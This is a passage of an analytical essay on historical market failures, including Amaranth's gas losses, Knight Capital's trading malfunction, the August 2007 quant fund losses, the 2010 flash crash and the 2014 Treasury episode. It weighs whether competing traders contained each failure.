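Amaranth lost nearly $600 million on 29 August, the last day of trading in gas for September. It was selling September gas and buying October gas, while another hedge fund, Centaurus, was buying September gas because it thought the price too low. Their September trades roughly balanced until Amaranth stopped at about 1:15 p.m., after NYMEX had asked it not to trade heavily in the closing half hour. Centaurus kept buying, and the September price rose by about 60 cents in the last hour. Amaranth's margin requirements rose by $944 million the next day.

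The subcommittee attributed the late jump largely to the two giants' trading, since no news about supply or demand had arrived in that hour. The jump is therefore poor evidence of a market discovering the right price. But the margin calls left Amaranth without the money to prop up its spreads, so betting against it became much less dangerous, and in September more and more traders sold.

### The sale of Amaranth's positions

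By Friday 15 September, Amaranth was down more than $2 billion for the month, and over the weekend it looked for buyers. John Arnold, who ran Centaurus, offered 45 to 60 cents for the March/April 2007 spread, which had closed at $1.15 on Friday. Amaranth refused. By the following Thursday the spread had fallen to 58 cents. Arnold had his own estimate of the position's value and the capital to act on it.

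Other rivals agreed to take over Amaranth's gas positions. Amaranth paid the bank Merrill Lynch about $250 million to take a quarter of them. On Wednesday, the hedge fund Citadel and JPMorgan Chase, which processed Amaranth's trades and held its collateral, took the rest at $2.15 billion below the previous day's market value. Till shows that gas prices steadied the next day. The two deals cost Amaranth about $2.4 billion, more than a third of its total loss.

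According to Institutional Investor's *Quick Thinking Contained Amaranth Woes*, the buyers expected the trades to be worth more once Amaranth no longer owned them, partly because the buyers were bigger than Amaranth. This makes sense if the price was low because everyone knew Amaranth had to sell. JPMorgan did not have to sell and could choose when to do so. Energy Risk's *JP Morgan takes on Amaranth's energy portfolio* reports that the bank passed on much of the portfolio within days and made money doing so.

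A rival that profits from taking over a failing trader's positions may also profit from making the failure worse. Amaranth later sued JPMorgan for allegedly doing this. In the complaint summarised in New York Supreme Court's *Amaranth LLC v JPMorgan Chase & Co* (2008), the fund alleged that the bank had blocked a transfer to Goldman Sachs for $1.85 billion, frightened Citadel away by questioning Amaranth's solvency, and then collected $725 million on its own deal with Citadel. JPMorgan replied that the Goldman transfer would have forced it to release collateral while the positions were still open. JPMorgan won, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in 2012, according to the bank's lawyers in Paul, Weiss' *Financial Services Litigation & Investigations Group*.

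Amaranth's loss had little effect outside the gas market. Annette Nazareth, a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said that it had caused "barely a ripple". In *Remarks Before the Conference of Business Economists*, Nazareth (2007) explained that the banks that dealt with Amaranth seem to have held enough collateral to cover what it owed them. A few returned the excess, which gave the fund cash to meet margin calls elsewhere. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Hedge Funds* (2006), Amaranth did not default on any of its counterparties.

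Some people in the gas market did pay for the mistake. The Municipal Gas Authority of Georgia told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that buying part of its winter gas in advance, while prices were high, had cost its customers $18 million.

Till attributes the difference from 1998 mainly to which firms held which positions. Spreads between months of gas delivery were not central to the business of the big international banks, so the banks did not share Amaranth's losses. The firms on the other side were probably gas producers and storage operators, which owned physical gas and gained from the fall. They also had no need to close their contracts when Amaranth wanted to close its own. This helps explain why the damage stayed local and why Amaranth had to pay so much to exit its positions.

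The comparison is imperfect because other things had changed since 1998. Nazareth credits banks with much better control of collateral after LTCM. She also notes that credit was cheap and markets were calm in September 2006, so risk managers could give Amaranth their full attention. She likens the episode to testing a car's brakes on a dry road, and doubts that the result would have been the same if several funds had been in trouble at once.

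### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs how this router came to trade without limit on 1 August 2012.

The trouble began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

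In July 2012 Knight added code to SMARS for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers switched on the new code by reusing a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if the new code replaced the old on every server. A technician copied it to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work.

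On the morning of 1 August, orders with the flag set to "yes" reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which sent out small orders continuously because it received no signal that the customers' orders were already complete. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost over $460 million.

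Knight had several chances to catch the fault. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails with an error message mentioning Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the account came to hold more than 3,000 times that amount. Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

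The orders ended when Knight itself stopped sending them, not because a rival stopped the program. Other traders took the opposite side of Knight's trades. Whenever Knight bought a share at a price its own buying had raised, the seller could buy it back for less once Knight's buying ended. The SEC found that some participants got better prices than they otherwise would have, and others got worse prices.

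This trading did not keep every price near its earlier level. In 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of the volume and contributed to a price move of more than 5%. In 37 of those 75, its share was above half and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight's loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion of shares it had bought or sold short, which gives a rough idea of how far prices came back. Part of that loss reflects the cost of getting rid of so large a portfolio quickly, so the average reversal was probably somewhat smaller.

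The New York Stock Exchange cancelled only the most extreme trades, in six stocks, so most of the gains and losses stood. Goldman Sachs bought Knight's unwanted portfolio at a discount. Within a week, a group of investors that included GETCO, a competing trading firm, put about $400 million into Knight for a majority stake, and Knight and GETCO merged the following year. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, the agency's first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the orders they send to the market.

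### Shared trades, spare capital and visible errors

| | LTCM | Amaranth | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did rivals hold the same trade? | Yes, including large banks | Few of the large banks did | No |
| Did they have spare capital? | Little, after their own losses | Yes, in calm markets | Yes, for a much smaller failure |
| Could they see the error? | Many thought the gaps too wide | Yes, for months | Probably within minutes |
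| Who ended the episode? | 14 firms convened by the New York Fed | Merrill Lynch, JPMorgan and Citadel | Knight's staff, then outside investors |

Recognising the error seems to have mattered least. Traders knew about Amaranth's mistake long before they could act on it, and many in 1998 believed that the price gaps LTCM had bet on would eventually close. They were right, since the 14 firms later wound up the fund at a modest profit.

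Rivals' capital mattered more than their number, though its effect is hard to separate from that of holding the same trade, since losses on a shared trade reduce everyone's capital at once. Centaurus could bid for Amaranth's positions because it had made money from the same fall in prices. LTCM had many more competitors than Amaranth did in the gas market, but their number helped little in 1998 because the natural buyers of LTCM's positions held the same trades and were losing money every day.

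Knight's counterparties had an easier task than either fund's rivals. Knight lost about a fourteenth of what Amaranth did, and its purchases nearly matched its short sales, so it pushed some shares up and others down without moving the whole market in one direction. Its counterparties also didn't need a long-range forecast. A sudden surge of orders in stocks with no news strongly suggested a malfunction, although a trader who guessed wrong might have been selling to someone who knew more.

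Even so, Amaranth and Knight provide the best evidence from markets for the multipolar-balance argument. In both cases a large participant went badly wrong, and competitors acting for their own profit kept most of the damage from spreading, without a state-organised rescue. Knight is especially relevant because computers did much of the trading on both sides.

Rivals that absorbed these failures protected the market but not the firms that failed. Amaranth's investors lost about 70% of their money, and Knight's shareholders lost most of their company. An economy can bear such losses because other firms can trade gas and route orders. This protection would be less reassuring if the failing agent were hard to replace, or if it harmed others before its losses stopped it, as Amaranth harmed MotherRock and gas customers in Georgia.

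People also ended both episodes. Amaranth's buyers had a weekend to examine its books and negotiate a price, and Knight's own staff had to shut off its orders. The traders selling to Knight at inflated prices had no reason to stop it, since Knight's counterparties gained about $10 million for every minute the fault continued.

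## August 2007: quantitative funds holding the same shares

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the United States suffered record losses. Several soon reported losses of 5% to 30% since the start of the month. Nearly all of the funds picked shares by computer. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ended that week about 1.5% higher, so a general fall in share prices cannot explain the losses. The funds competed with one another, built their own models and kept them secret, so the episode is a good test of whether rival automated traders make independent mistakes.

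### Separate models, similar portfolios

A long/short equity fund buys shares it expects to do well and sells short those it expects to do badly. Many such funds keep the two sides equal, which makes them roughly market-neutral. If every share falls by 5%, a fund with $100 million on each side loses $5 million on the shares it owns and gains $5 million on its short sales. It profits whenever the shares it owns do better than those it has sold short, whichever way the market moves.

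The leverage of a fund of this kind is the total value of its long and short positions divided by its capital. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) gives the example of a firm with $25 million of capital that owns $100 million of shares and has sold another $100 million short. Its leverage is 8, and a profit of $2 million is a return of 8% on its capital.

Quantitative funds had once differed more from one another. Statistical arbitrage funds traded hundreds or thousands of shares, held them for seconds to days, and bet that short-lived price moves would reverse. Others traded more slowly and relied on company accounts and earnings forecasts. By 2007 the fast traders had added slower strategies to invest more money, while traditional stock pickers had adopted software to screen shares. The 130/30 funds, which bought $130 of shares and sold $30 short for every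 $100 their clients invested, probably chose their short sales from much the same signals.

The models resembled one another because firms built them from much the same data. Each firm searched past prices and company accounts for patterns that would have made money. For example, shares that are cheap relative to a company's accounts have tended to outperform, as have shares that rose over the previous six months. Many firms also controlled risk with software from the same few vendors, which made their portfolios more alike. Firms could therefore end up with similar portfolios without copying one another, whereas some of LTCM's imitators had copied it. One database listed more than 600 long/short funds and over 100 market-neutral ones in 2007, but the number of independent portfolios among them was probably much smaller.

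### Thinner profits and more borrowing

Hedge funds rarely disclose their trades, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy with public share prices and used it as a gauge. Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better:

amount of share i = −(yesterday's return on share i − yesterday's average return) / N

Here N is the number of shares. If the average share rose by 1%, the strategy buys three units of a share that fell by 2% and sells short two units of one that rose by 3%. This contrarian strategy earns money when prices reverse after a hurried sale or purchase, much as a market maker does. It loses money when prices keep moving the same way for days, as they would if someone were selling a large portfolio in stages.

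| Year | Average daily return | Leverage needed to match the 1998 return |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38% | |
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 |
| 2005 | 0.26% | 4.4 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 |
| 2007 (to August) | 0.13% | 9.0 |

These returns are unrealistically high because they ignore trading costs, which would have been enormous for a strategy that rebalanced positions in almost 4,800 stocks every day in 1995. The decline in returns is more credible, since fund managers had noticed it too. Apart from rounding, the leverage for each year is 2 × 0.57% divided by that year's return. These leverage figures are calculated rather than taken from records of fund borrowing, but Khandani and Lo (2008), in a second paper also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, describe leverage of 4 to 10 as quite common among such funds.

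Competition explains much of the decline. By the start of 2007, the long/short and market-neutral funds in the database managed more than $160 billion, and as more money went into trading on the same small price errors, each dollar earned less. Lower share price volatility also contributed, as did smaller price steps. US exchanges had cut the smallest step from 12.5 cents in the mid-1990s to one cent in 2001, which reduced profits for anyone who relied on small price gaps.

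The funds were partly responsible for that calm. They bought shares that others were rushing to sell and sold shares that others were rushing to buy, which dampened price swings, as Friedman said successful speculators would. But low volatility made high leverage look safe, and funds competing for investors benefited from using it, in what Khandani and Lo call an arms race. An agreement to cut leverage would not last, because each fund would gain by breaking it while the others kept to it.

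In the cascade model, when funds at their limits raise their leverage from 2 to 8 on the same capital, the loop gain increases 28-fold. Competition had made the funds better at correcting small pricing errors but much less able to survive a large one.

### The week of 6 August

The trouble began outside the stock market, with losses on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to Americans with poor credit. These losses ruined two funds at the bank Bear Stearns in June. In July another fund, Sowood, lost more than half its value and sold its portfolio to Citadel. The table shows what happened to shares in the week after the July accounts, and the simulated contrarian strategy's returns at its basic leverage of 2 and at a leverage of 8.

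| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Contrarian strategy | With leverage of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

On Monday the strategy still made money for the day. On Tuesday it lost more than twice its typical daily move in 2006, although the market rose, and on Wednesday the loss more than doubled. By evening one fund at Highbridge Capital Management was down 18% for the month. Many funds probably reduced their positions before trading resumed on Thursday, some by choice and others because they had reached limits set by their lenders.

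On Thursday the S&P 500 fell by almost 3%, perhaps partly because funds that mainly owned shares were now selling too. Bad news also came that day from the French bank BNP Paribas, which had stopped withdrawals from three mortgage-related funds. A contrarian portfolio with a leverage of 8 would have lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which are practically impossible if returns follow a bell curve. One of Goldman's funds reportedly lost more than 30% that week.

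On Friday most of the price moves reversed. A portfolio with a leverage of 8 that kept its positions all week would have lost about 5.5%. If its manager had halved the positions on Thursday evening, it would have lost about 15%, because it would have caught only half the rebound. Cutting risk was prudent for each fund, but the combined selling helped cause Thursday's losses and left the sellers with little chance of recovering them.

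### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo propose that someone quickly closed one or more large market-neutral portfolios on 7 and 8 August. The seller may have been a bank's trading desk or a multi-strategy fund that had lost money on mortgages and sold shares because they were the easiest assets to turn into cash. Closing such a portfolio means selling the shares it owns and buying back those it has sold short. This lowers the price of the shares similar funds own and raises the price of those they have sold short. These funds lose money on both sets of positions while the index hardly moves, and when they cut their own positions, the losses spread further.

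This does not depend on whether the shares were well chosen. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy of buying shares with odd identification numbers and selling short those with even ones. If one large fund closed such a portfolio quickly, every other fund that followed the rule would lose money.

Friday's rebound fits a hurried sale better than a lasting failure of the funds' models. The losses were also largest in the shares that such funds would have been trading. Khandani and Lo sorted shares into ten groups by company size and ran the strategy in each. From Tuesday to Thursday, it lost more than 8% in four of the middle groups, but it lost only about 3.5% among the largest companies and made about 2.5% among the smallest. Quantitative funds could make little profit from the largest companies, and shares in the smallest were too hard to trade in bulk.

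The contrarian strategy made money on 18 of the 21 trading days in August 1998, while LTCM was collapsing. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007 more firms combined bond and share strategies, more money followed the share strategies, and leverage was higher. Losses on mortgages could therefore force firms to sell unrelated shares.

### Two bursts of selling and a retreat by market makers

To find out when the selling began, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of about 805 million individual trades from July to September 2007. They formed five portfolios from the 1,500 companies in a broad US index. For three, they ranked the companies by value, comparing the share price with book value (assets minus debts), earnings or cash flow. For the other two, they ranked the companies by momentum in share price or earnings. Each portfolio bought the highest-ranked tenth of shares and sold short the lowest-ranked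 tenth.

If funds were closing portfolios like these, investors should have traded unusually large amounts of the shares at both ends of the rankings, and they did. The rankings always explained less than 5% of the differences in trading activity between shares before July, but more than 10% in early August.

Price movements during the day point to two bursts of selling. The first ran from 10:45 to about 11:30 on Wednesday 1 August. The second ran from the market's opening until about 13:00 on Monday 6 August, and was apparently heaviest in financial companies. Both times, someone seems to have been closing a portfolio that owned shares with high book value relative to their price and had sold short companies with fast-growing earnings. The two portfolios' other holdings appear to have differed, so there may have been more than one seller.

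Khandani and Lo also simulated a market maker that, every five minutes, bought the tenth of shares that had just fallen most and sold short the tenth that had just risen most. Its average five-minute trade earned 4.3 hundredths of a per cent on Friday 3 August, then lost 1.3 hundredths on Monday, 1.1 on Tuesday, 18.7 on Wednesday and 9.8 on Thursday. It did not make money again until 14 August.

Trading in the shares at the ends of the rankings was heavy all week, so it does not easily explain why the losses jumped on Wednesday, 8 August. Khandani and Lo conjecture that hedge funds acting as market makers withdrew capital that day, after learning from two days of losses how much selling was still to come. Unlike the exchanges' official market makers, who had a duty to keep trading, hedge funds could leave without notice. Those that stayed did well. The positions that the daily contrarian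 strategy would have chosen from Wednesday's price moves returned 8.2% over the next five days, even at a leverage of 2.

Khandani and Lo inferred the date of this withdrawal by elimination, so it is less certain than the losses. They also estimated how far trades of a given size moved prices, a more direct sign of missing market makers. That estimate was already high in late July and did not jump again until Friday 10 August, when the funds' losses were reversing.

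### What the price record leaves open

Khandani and Lo repeatedly warn in both papers that their conclusions are tentative, because they had no access to the records of funds or their lenders. Prices and trading volumes are evidence for a large, temporary wave of selling in shares that many quantitative funds held, but they do not show who sold or why. Several managers may each have decided to reduce risk while mortgage markets were in trouble, without knowing how many others held the same shares. Their combined sales could have affected prices and volumes in much the same way as one fund's forced sale. This possibility is more troubling for the multipolar-balance argument, because the crash would have started without any trader failing or making an obvious mistake.

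The evidence that selling began in July is weaker. Value portfolios lost money throughout that month, but cheap shares often belong to companies in financial difficulty, so investors worried about credit had a separate reason to sell them. The unusual trading at both ends of the rankings supports the unwind hypothesis but does not rule out credit worries as the cause.

In 2007 Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. A year later they thought even those directly involved might not have understood the wider situation. *Trading with the Crowd* (2021) nevertheless treats overlap between portfolios as a demonstrated cause of the losses. There is good evidence that the portfolios overlapped, but the event that started the selling has only been inferred.

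It is also unclear why prices recovered. The selling may have ended, or investors with fresh capital may have bought the shares that had fallen too far. If these buyers caused the recovery, rivals corrected a large pricing error within days and without a rescue, but too late to help the funds that had already sold.

### Measures of crowding

Crowding is hard to measure because every purchase is also someone else's sale. *Model-Free Market Risk Hedging Using Crowding Networks* (2023) compares portfolios by linking funds to the shares they hold and deriving a crowding signal from the resulting network. But the quarterly reports that large US managers must file leave out short sales, which make up half of a market-neutral portfolio.

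Volpati, Benzaquen and colleagues (2020), in *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding*, looked at trades instead. They calculated which shares a typical momentum investor would need to buy or sell each day, then checked whether actual orders in about 1,600 US stocks tended to go in the same direction. The correlation was only about 1%, but it was far too consistent to be chance, and it rose between 2012 and 2018. They also estimated that the cost of trading in the same direction as other investors had wiped out nearly all the profit of the standard momentum strategy. Results for value strategies and strategies that favour small companies were too noisy to show a trend.

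A longer set of records from institutional investors, covering 1999 to 2014, shows no clear rise in momentum crowding. This is only weak evidence against Khandani and Lo's account of a growing crowd, because the records come largely from pension funds and asset managers, not highly leveraged hedge funds. The method also measures whether investors trade in the same direction, not how much they have borrowed, so it cannot show how severe a forced sale would be.

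*Radical Complexity* (2021) argues that crowding hurts funds that bet on prices returning to normal but may help momentum funds up to a point, since new buyers push prices further in the direction earlier funds have bet on. It also finds "no smoking gun" for the popular view that crowding caused the poor returns of similar strategies in the years before the paper appeared.

### Losses in 2025 and 2026

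Quantitative funds lost money together again in the summer of 2025, though far more slowly. Goldman Sachs estimated that the funds that trade shares lost 4.2% between June and late July, while US shares rose about 8% and human stock pickers avoided similar losses. According to MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025), shares that many investors had sold short rose strongly, and shares in profitable companies lagged. These moves would have hurt a typical quantitative fund whether or not its rivals held the same positions.

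MSCI, which sells risk models and crowding scores, suspects that funds were also leaving crowded positions. When many funds trade the same shares, those shares tend to move together more than their size or riskiness would explain. This extra co-movement fell during June and July, as it would if funds were leaving those positions. But MSCI had no data on the funds' holdings to confirm this, and it calls its account plausible. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) reports that funds regained only about 30% of the month's losses in the last week of July.

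The evidence is somewhat better for October 2026, when hedge funds sold shares in AI-related companies. Goldman Sachs lends to many hedge funds and processes their trades, so it could see its clients selling a group of about 100 such shares day after day. According to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week as AI Trades* (2026), the bank compared human stock pickers, quantitative funds and funds that combine several strategies. From the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025, the three groups never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day, but they did three times in 2026, most recently on 15 October.

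Some of that shared loss came from falling markets, since South Korea's main share index dropped more than 7% the same day. Not every large firm lost money, either. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) reports that Millennium lost 2.3% and Balyasny 3.4% over the month, while Citadel's Wellington fund gained 1.7% and a smaller rival, Quantedge, gained 7.2%.

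## May 2010: automated traders withdraw within minutes

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour, though no news explained either move. Regulators had a record of every trade in the market where the fall began, including the accounts on both sides. They could therefore see how competing programs responded to the same shock much more closely than Khandani and Lo, who had to infer from prices that market makers withdrew in August 2007.

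### The sell program and the five-second pause

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades only on an electronic market run by CME Group in Chicago. The official account is a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* identifies the company as Waddell & Reed, which had made similar trades for decades.

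Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled the market that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or market conditions. The company's previous sale of this size had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb, because the same contract can change hands many times. If investors trade 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders also trade contracts among themselves and raise that first minute's volume to 20,000, the program sells 1,800, even though no new investors want to own them.

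On 6 May, the first buyers of E-minis included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis while selling the underlying shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The joint report compared this rapid buying and reselling to a game of hot potato.

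By 2:45:28, unfilled buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at CME then stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still add, change or cancel orders. The safeguard is meant to interrupt chains of stop orders, standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

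CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing liquidity. The sell program's trading record supports this. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes afterward, while prices were rising. The program was still selling, so the number of willing buyers had increased. A single case cannot show whether the pause brought them back or the low price would have done so anyway.

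### Share trades at a penny and at $100,000

Some shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Sell orders, many of them stop orders from small investors, reached exchanges that most market makers had left. There they were matched with stub quotes, offers to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000 that market makers posted only because exchange rules required them to quote some price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent, and some Apple shares sold for nearly $100,000.

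A separate account by CME Group describes how halts on one exchange failed to protect these shares. The New York Stock Exchange suspended automatic trading in Accenture at 2:46:10 so that buyers could gather. Other exchanges did not have to follow, so orders went to them instead, where there may have been even fewer buyers. Less than two minutes later, Accenture fell to one cent. Procter & Gamble followed the same pattern, dropping from around $60 to $39.37. All E-mini trading takes place on one market, so a pause there stops all of it. CME had an interest in contrasting these halts with its own, but the times of the trades support its account.

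According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, after the market closed the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator cancelled the trades made at prices more than 60% away from the 2:40 price. They let many other trades at badly depressed prices stand.

### Why firms stopped trading

Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether to restart them. According to the joint report, they considered whether the prices were data errors, whether the firm's computers could handle the volume of orders, and whether the exchanges might later cancel some of its trades. They also considered whether the firm was close to its limits on losses or positions, which tighten in practice as volatility rises.

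A firm that bought shares cheaply during the crash could still lose money if the exchange later cancelled the purchase. Suppose a share traded at $40 before the crash, and a firm buys 10,000 shares at $15 and resells them at $30, for an apparent profit of $150,000. The exchange later cancels the purchase, which was 62.5% below the earlier price, but not the sale, which was only 25% below it. The firm now owes 10,000 shares that it must buy at $40, so it loses $100,000. On 6 May nobody knew in advance how far below the earlier price a trade had to be for the exchanges to cancel it.

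Each of these reasons would have justified leaving even if all of a firm's rivals had stayed. But each departure thinned the order book further, which made prices stranger and gave the remaining firms more reason to leave.

### How sixteen fast accounts behaved

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses the exchange's audit trail to study E-mini trading from 3 to 6 May. The joint report relied partly on an early version of this analysis, so the two sources are not independent. The researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much each traded and how large a position it kept.

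| Category | How the study defined it | What it did during the fall |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 busiest accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little | Bought at first, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause |
| Market makers | The other accounts with the same habits, about 190 a day | Bought, and kept what they had bought until after the pause |
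| Fundamental buyers and sellers | Accounts whose net purchases or sales were at least 15% of their day's trading | Sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than buyers bought |
| Opportunistic traders | Other accounts, including many arbitrageurs | Took on most of that difference |
| Small traders | Accounts that traded fewer than 10 contracts that day | Too small to matter |

The study classified the high-frequency traders and market makers by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, so a firm that behaved unusually on 6 May stayed in its category.

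High-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of trading on the earlier days, yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Market makers never held more than 1,500. Combined, the two groups held fewer than 6,000 contracts, while the difference between fundamental selling and buying was almost six times as large. The competing firms' heavy trading had made them seem willing to hold more than they were.

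Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the two groups changed their behaviour. For each second, they compared the change in a group's holdings with the price change in that second and the 20 before it. On ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, then reverse direction about ten seconds later. This pattern did not change significantly during the price collapse. Market makers normally bought as the price fell, but their pattern changed during the collapse.

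In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their response to the selling made it worse. The later result is compatible with this. Selling 2,000 contracts to get back to a small position is routine when the order book is full. The same rule had a different effect on 6 May because other traders' orders had gone. When trading paused, buyers were offering to take only about 1,000 contracts.

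Kyle (2014) argues in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that these firms held positions too small to have caused or prevented the crash. He adds that their trading with one another raised volume, which sped up the sell program.

The study used data on completed trades, which did not cover orders that firms cancelled or never placed. High-frequency traders could have kept the same pattern of trading while offering to buy far fewer contracts at any one time. The second-by-second results are therefore consistent with orders disappearing from the book.

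### Disputes over the cause

CME objected to the blame placed on the mutual fund company. The company's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while its program was running. Prices had also been falling before the program started. But high-frequency traders inflated the volume by trading with one another, so these percentages understate the order's relative size. The order was about 12 times the roughly 6,000 contracts that the fast intermediaries were willing to hold.

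Accounts also differed on how the program had sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that it only posted offers for others to accept. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, found that half its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. Normally, if E-minis become cheaper than the shares they track, arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares until the prices match. This lets a seller in Chicago reach buyers in New York. If arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the buyers in its own market, and the same order lowers the price much further. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices of the same shares stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first.

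The paper describes its evidence as suggestive, and arbitrageurs may have stopped because prices were already moving too fast to trust. In that case, the breakdown was an early stage of the withdrawal and not a separate cause. Either way, the breakdown is a serious problem for the idea that rivals correct errors, because buyers elsewhere cannot help if nobody connects them to the seller. *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (Madhavan, 2012) also found that price moves were more extreme in securities whose trading was split among many venues.

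In April 2015, US authorities brought a case against Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program kept large sell orders just above the market price and moved them away whenever the price came near. According to the CFTC, these orders made up more than a fifth of all visible sell orders for much of the two hours before the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

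His plea did not establish that he caused the crash. He had used similar methods on many other days without causing a crash, and he switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. Researchers who later reconstructed the order book millisecond by millisecond thought his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. The orders may have discouraged some buyers earlier in the afternoon.

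A large seller, an unsettled market and failing arbitrage could all have added to the pressure, but no account reliably estimates how much each contributed. Without the shortage of buyers, none of them explains why the price fell so far.

### Treasury bonds on 15 October 2014

*The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint staff report by the U.S. Department of the Treasury and four other agencies, describes a similar episode in the market for US government bonds, this time without a large seller or buyer to blame. A bond's yield, the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, falls when its price rises. Between 9:33 and 9:39 a.m., the yield on the ten-year bond fell by 0.16 percentage points, and by 9:45 it had regained most of that. Its range for the whole day was 0.37 points. The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, all of which had major policy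 news.

The only notable news that morning was a slightly weak retail sales report at 8:30. Based on past experience, a report like that should have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage points. The yield fell by 0.11 percentage points within 25 minutes, perhaps partly because many leveraged funds had bet on rising interest rates and were closing those bets. But no group of traders changed its position much during the 12 minutes after 9:33, so those trades do not explain the sudden reversal.

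By then, automated firms trading with their own money accounted for more than half of trading, and banks for much of the rest. To protect themselves, the banks quoted worse prices and for brief periods made almost no offers to sell bonds, while the automated firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but cut the amounts they offered. Depth, the quantity waiting in the order book, dropped to about 20% of its average for that time of day.

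A small investor might hardly have noticed, because the best prices still looked normal. But someone buying $100 million of bonds would have used up the offers at the best price and paid more and more for the rest. Trading never stopped, volume rose to six to ten times its usual level, and no exchange had to cancel a trade.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury and the other agencies also found that some of the automated firms' programs kept offering to trade with anyone, which probably helped prevent gaps in prices. Others added to the price swings by buying as prices rose and selling as they fell, even though the firms' combined position barely changed. This mix fits the multipolar-balance argument better than a general retreat would have, but the programs that steadied the market offered too little to outweigh the others.

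The price turned at about the time large sell orders became visible in the futures market. Traders there can see only the ten price levels nearest the current price, so these orders, which had been waiting at higher prices, appeared only as the price climbed. Most of them never traded, because the price turned before reaching them. The timing may be a coincidence, but it suggests that programs can change direction just because orders on the other side become visible. The five-second pause in 2010 could have worked similarly, by giving willing buyers time to appear.

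### Cheaper trading on ordinary days

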